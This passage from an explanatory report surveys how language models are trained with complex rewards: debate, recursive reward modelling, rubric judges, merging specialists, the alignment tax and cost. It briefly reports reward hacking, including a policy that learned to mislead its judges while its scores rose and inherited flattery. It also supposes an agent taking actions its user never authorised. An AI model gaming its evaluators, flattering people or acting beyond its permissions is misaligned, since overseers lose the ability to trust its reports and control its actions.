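None of these three experiments used debate verdicts to train a language model on open-ended work. Hubinger points out that debate resembles the self-play that trained AlphaZero. But unlike a game of Go, which a program can score, each debate needs a human judge, and this limits the amount of training data. A developer could train a model to predict the human verdicts, but the debaters would then be optimising against a reward model, with the usual risk of over-optimisation.

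### Splitting up the evaluation

*Recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains assistants to help the judge. To train a policy to write research reports, a developer would first divide the evaluation into smaller jobs. One assistant might check the statistics, another compare each citation with its source, and a third search for studies the report left out. People can judge this work without help, so the developer would train each assistant with ordinary RLHF.

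The judge then assesses whole reports using the assistants' findings. The statistics assistant flags the change in class sizes, and the search assistant finds two larger studies that showed no effect. The judge's verdicts train a reward model, which then trains the policy that writes reports. That policy can later serve as an assistant for a harder job, such as evaluating a five-year research plan. People make judgements at every level, with assistants to help them evaluate anything difficult.

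The plan assumes that the evaluation splits into parts that are easier to judge than the whole, and that small errors at one level don't grow at the next. For example, if the statistics assistant has learned to approve any analysis with a large sample, every report-writing policy trained with its help can exploit that weakness.

DeepSeekMath-V2 has a similar structure on a small scale. People graded the verifier's analyses, those grades were used to train a meta-verifier, the meta-verifier helped train the verifier, and the verifier was used to train the model that writes proofs. This arrangement suits mathematics because a proof is valid if every step is valid and the steps together establish the claim. A research report, however, can have correct statistics, accurate citations and a complete survey of earlier work, and still answer an unimportant question. An assistant could judge the question's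 importance, but its judgement would be no easier to evaluate than the report.

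## Whether complex-reward training can compete

Assistants, critics and debaters can make a judge's scores more accurate, but each score then takes more work to produce. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how the finished model compares with one trained on simple rewards.

A fair comparison would start both training runs from the same base model and give them the same total budget for labels, rubrics, reward models and computation. It would then evaluate the results using real outcomes or judges who had no part in the training. Independent evaluation matters because the judging criteria can change the result. When Mahmoud and colleagues had judges compare a rubric-trained model with its starting point, the winner depended on whether the judges used the rubric.

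### One base model, several rewards

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a comparison in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. The prompts were competition maths problems, web questions mostly about science and engineering, or open-ended chat requests. In some runs, a verifier compared the final answer with a key. In others, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole response without seeing a reference answer.

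In the table, MATH500 and the much harder AIME test maths, and HumanEval tests programming. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the policy's responses to open-ended requests with another model's. All figures are percentages.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, answer key | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
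| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half maths with answer key, half chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half maths, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |

The choice of reward made little difference on maths and code. Although the chat policy was trained without an answer key, it nearly matched the maths-trained policy on every maths and code benchmark except AIME. The gap was wide on open-ended requests, where maths training alone produced 45% of the chat policy's improvement on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% on Arena-Hard. More checkable data did not seem to improve on this. General-Reasoner, an earlier model of the same size trained on 230,000 checkable questions, scored 30.3% and 65.0% on the two benchmarks.

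The reward model improved conversation more when the prompts called for more than a correct answer. Replacing the answer key with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with maths prompts and 12.7 with web questions. In a competition problem, there is little for a reward model to score beyond whether the solution is correct.

The runs also used similar amounts of computation. On the same maths prompts, using the reward model raised training time from 2.6 to 3.0 hours on eight GPUs, or about 15%. But these times don't include building the reward model or collecting the human preferences used to train it. A developer who can download a suitable reward model avoids that work, while one in a specialised field may have to do all of it.

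No people judged the results. The chat policy also ranked first under a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its lead over the maths policy fell from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard. The chat policy wrote longer responses, though most of its lead on Arena-Hard remained after an adjustment for length and formatting.

The runs were also short, at about 61,000 rollouts each, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Such short training may mainly bring out abilities the base model already has. Mahmoud and colleagues point to earlier work in which models made substantial gains on checkable tasks even with spurious rewards, so similar gains from two rewards don't prove that the rewards are equally effective for training. Yin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Training on 1,000 chat prompts produced about two thirds of the gain on MATH500 and all of the gain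 on HumanEval, while AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising as they added prompts.

AIME scores of 12% to 14% are also far below what long training can reach. The far larger model in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) scored 97% on the 2025 AIME after thousands of training steps. Yin's experiment doesn't show whether a preference reward model could train a policy to that level.

### How far skills carry over

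Some developers hope that training on maths and code builds general reasoning, so that complex rewards are needed only to steer the model towards the tone and priorities that people want. Steering should take relatively few rollouts, so the total cost could be low even if each score is expensive. If training instead improves mainly the skills it rewards, a developer who wants good advice has to train on advice at the same scale as on maths.

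Results are mixed on whether training in one subject helps in another, even when both have checkable answers. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on maths improved coding and training on code improved maths, and attributes this mainly to better reasoning. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), maths training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. Code training helped an instruction-tuned model on most other tasks, but a base model learned the rigid format of the code data, so the graders sometimes could not find its answers to other questions. Some of the apparent harm was therefore a formatting problem, which is much easier to fix than lost ability.

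Transfer can also be mostly one-way. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to choose the best of several attempted answers. Training on maths improved their choices in code, but training on code did little for maths, perhaps because test suites are noisier than maths checkers. Microsoft AI likewise found that maths and science tasks helped a model learn to use tools, while tool-use tasks did not affect its performance in maths and science.

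There is some evidence that training on simple rewards harms performance on open-ended work. When Yin and colleagues trained their chat-trained policy further on maths with an answer key, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%. Its Arena-Hard score barely changed, so the damage may be narrow.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a much larger model. In the last stage of training, the model's score rose from 89.3% to 94.1% on AIME 2025 and from 67.8% to 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1% to 86.2%, although its score on hard general prompts rose by 4.1 points. That stage combined what several specialised models had learned, so the fall in creative writing can't be attributed to simple rewards alone.

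The optimistic view fits the results on maths and code better than those on conversation. Training a base model on simple rewards made it better at conversation, but progress then appeared to stall. Even that improvement may overstate transfer, because a base model has not yet learned to behave as an assistant, and almost any training that makes it answer the question and stop would probably raise its score. Yin and colleagues tested only single responses. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could run hundreds of experiments but misjudged what the results showed, which is consistent with skills not transferring far beyond what developers had rewarded.

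### How developers combine the rewards

Several developers now train specialist models with reinforcement learning and then merge them. Microsoft AI trained one specialist for maths, science and competitive coding, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model to imitate all three and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning.

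The helpfulness specialist learned from a reward model trained on human preferences, from model judges, and from programs that checked requirements such as a word limit. Microsoft AI found that the programs were harder to exploit and made training more stable. Judges with rubrics tended to push the model towards longer answers, so a separate check penalised responses whose length fell outside the normal range for the prompt. For style, judges that scored responses 0, 1 or 2 worked better than judges that used finer scales or rubrics written for each prompt.

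Adding these scores together would let a good score on one quality make up for a failure on another. In an audit, 87.8% of the responses that broke Microsoft AI's safety policy still got at least 3 out of 5 from the reward model. Microsoft AI therefore gives any unsafe response the minimum reward, however well written it is. For some other prompts, it ranks the rewards by priority. For example, if one of four responses exceeds a required word limit, it scores the responses only on the word limit, and it uses the reward model to compare them only when all four comply.

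The examples used to merge the specialists show how little text the helpfulness training took up:

| Kind of example | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, science and coding | 56% | 89% |
| Software engineering and tool use | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

The average maths, science or coding example was about 26 times as long as the average helpfulness example. Microsoft AI found it important to balance the mixture by number of examples, and reports that the resulting imbalance in tokens didn't harm helpfulness or safety. This supports the idea that steering takes little training, but the table covers imitation, not reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI says its maths and science run was the longest of the three, but doesn't give each run's share of the computation.

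Xiaomi's specialists covered search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. Programs and a model judge checked answers to problems with known solutions, and a stronger judge scored helpfulness and safety using rubrics and reference answers. To merge the specialists, Xiaomi had the new model (the student) write its own responses and compared its probability for each token with that of the relevant specialist (the teacher). The advantage of token $t$ is

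$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $A_{\text{outcome}}$ is the ordinary advantage from scoring the whole response, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the first term is +0.69, and the student becomes more likely to write that token. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the term is −1.39.

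The first term has the same form whether the teacher learned from an answer key or a human-preference model. *Motif 3* (2026) drops the second term, so its student learned from seven specialists without verifier scores. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). With this method, a developer can collect difficult judgements once, while training a specialist, and pass the results on to later models at little extra expense. The student will presumably inherit the specialist's faults, including any flattery its reward model encouraged.

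On six of the twelve benchmarks Xiaomi reports, the best teacher was a model trained with reinforcement learning, and all six benchmarks test mathematics, coding or tool use. For both sets of open-ended prompts, including creative writing, the best teacher was the student itself before merging. Xiaomi doesn't list a writing specialist, so this may reflect its priorities more than the limits of complex rewards.

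*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) offers an alternative to merging specialists. It puts criteria checked by programs and criteria scored by judges into one rubric, and trains on both in the same GRPO loop. Other developers avoid complex rewards in this stage. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models, trained mainly for agentic coding, whose reinforcement learning used only verifiable rewards. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains a similar choice on the grounds that a program could check the answer to every prompt in its data, so a reward model would only have added noise.

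Developers publish much less about how they divide their effort between the two kinds of reward. NVIDIA reports training Nemotron 3 Super with 21 verifiers on 37 datasets, using about 1.2 million rollouts, but doesn't say how many of those rollouts a program scored and how many a judge scored. Xiaomi lists 320,000 tasks for training agents but doesn't say how many open-ended prompts its judge scored. Without those numbers, or ablations that remove one kind of reward, outsiders can't tell how much the complex rewards contributed to the finished models.

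### The alignment tax

Training a model to suit human preferences can make it worse at other things, which is known as the *alignment tax*. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the RLHF training removed much of the loss, and contractors liked the answers just as much. This worked better than a stronger KL penalty.

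Turning GPT-3 into the largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, counting both imitation and reinforcement learning, or 1.8% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second.) These figures leave out the contractors' labour.

Recent models can still lose ability in this way, but developers have found ways to limit the loss. In its final round of training on safety and style, Microsoft AI kept a small share of maths and coding problems and allowed responses of up to 128,000 tokens. Without both measures, the model slowly got worse at complex reasoning, though Microsoft AI doesn't say by how much. Ouyang's remedy was similar, but it used old training text instead of problems that exercise the old skill.

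Other results show little or no loss of other abilities after training on complex rewards. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), a model's scores for code editing, following instructions, long documents, reliable knowledge and mathematics stayed stable or improved slightly after reinforcement learning on open-ended application tasks. Yin and colleagues' chat-trained policy scored higher than the base model on every maths and code test, though it scored about five points lower than the maths-trained policy on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems.

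These studies use different starting points. A chat-trained model can be better at maths than its base model and still worse than it would have been after the same amount of maths training. The second comparison matters more to a developer with a fixed budget, but testing a model before and after chat training provides only the first.

Combining rewards sometimes beat using either one alone. Yin and colleagues trained one policy on maths with an answer key and then on chat with the reward model. It scored 83.2% on MATH500, 14.7% on AIME and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, higher on all three than either kind of training alone, but the two full stages took about twice the computation. A policy trained on both rewards in a single stage scored 81.0% on MATH500, a lead of just over a point that could easily be chance on 500 problems, and was well behind the chat-only policy on AlpacaEval 2. With equal computation,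 mixing the rewards looks more like a compromise between maths and chat than an improvement in both.

The order of the stages also mattered. Training on maths last gave a higher AlpacaEval 2 score (52.2%) than training on chat last (48.8%), but lower maths scores. Developers therefore can't assume that training on human preferences last will produce the most likeable model.

### Training competitiveness

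Complex rewards are practical when a model can score a response in seconds and many runs can share the same labels, as in Yin's experiment. This is true of ordinary conversation, style and much short-form writing, although Plesner and colleagues note that rubric rewards depend heavily on the quality of the verifier.

The extra compute needed for complex rewards also matters less now that reinforcement learning on simple rewards has grown. Microsoft AI's largest run used 4,864 chips, 4,096 of them just to generate rollouts. When reasoning problems take up most of that capacity, short conversational responses add little to the total compute.

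This doesn't extend to work that takes an expert an hour to judge or a year to show results. Reward models and model judges avoid those delays by serving as a proxy, but someone still has to check whether the proxy has stopped working. A company that sells only coding tools can skip much of this work, as the Laguna and Mellum models suggest. Complex rewards therefore put a developer at a disadvantage mainly when its rivals can sell a useful product without them.

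### Performance competitiveness

Makers of general-purpose models use both kinds of reward, so the practical comparison is between a combination and simple rewards alone. The combination produces a model that is better at conversation, at least when other models judge it. Adding complex rewards seems to reduce ability in mathematics and code only slightly if the developer keeps some checkable problems in the training data.

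Human raters have compared one such combination, MAI-Thinking-1, with commercial rivals. On 1,276 everyday tasks, they preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of comparisons and preferred Sonnet in 45%. Against the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, they preferred MAI-Thinking-1 in 43% and Opus in 52%. They liked MAI-Thinking-1's style and concision better than those of Opus, but found it slightly worse at following instructions and getting facts right. The models had different base models and budgets, so the results don't isolate the effect of the rewards.

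A model could also fail commercially because of behaviour that benchmarks don't measure. Suppose an agent leads the coding benchmarks but, in internal tests, sometimes does things its user has not authorised. This behaviour is hard to score because it depends on what the user would have allowed. If the developer can't correct it in time, the launch may have to be postponed.

The evidence for expert work is much more limited. Yin's runs were short, and in the longer experiment by Liu and colleagues, a policy learned to mislead the judges while its scores kept rising. Microsoft AI publishes curves showing steady improvement over thousands of steps in mathematics and coding, but no such curve of human ratings for its helpfulness specialist, so it is unclear whether people would have seen the same steady improvement in helpfulness.
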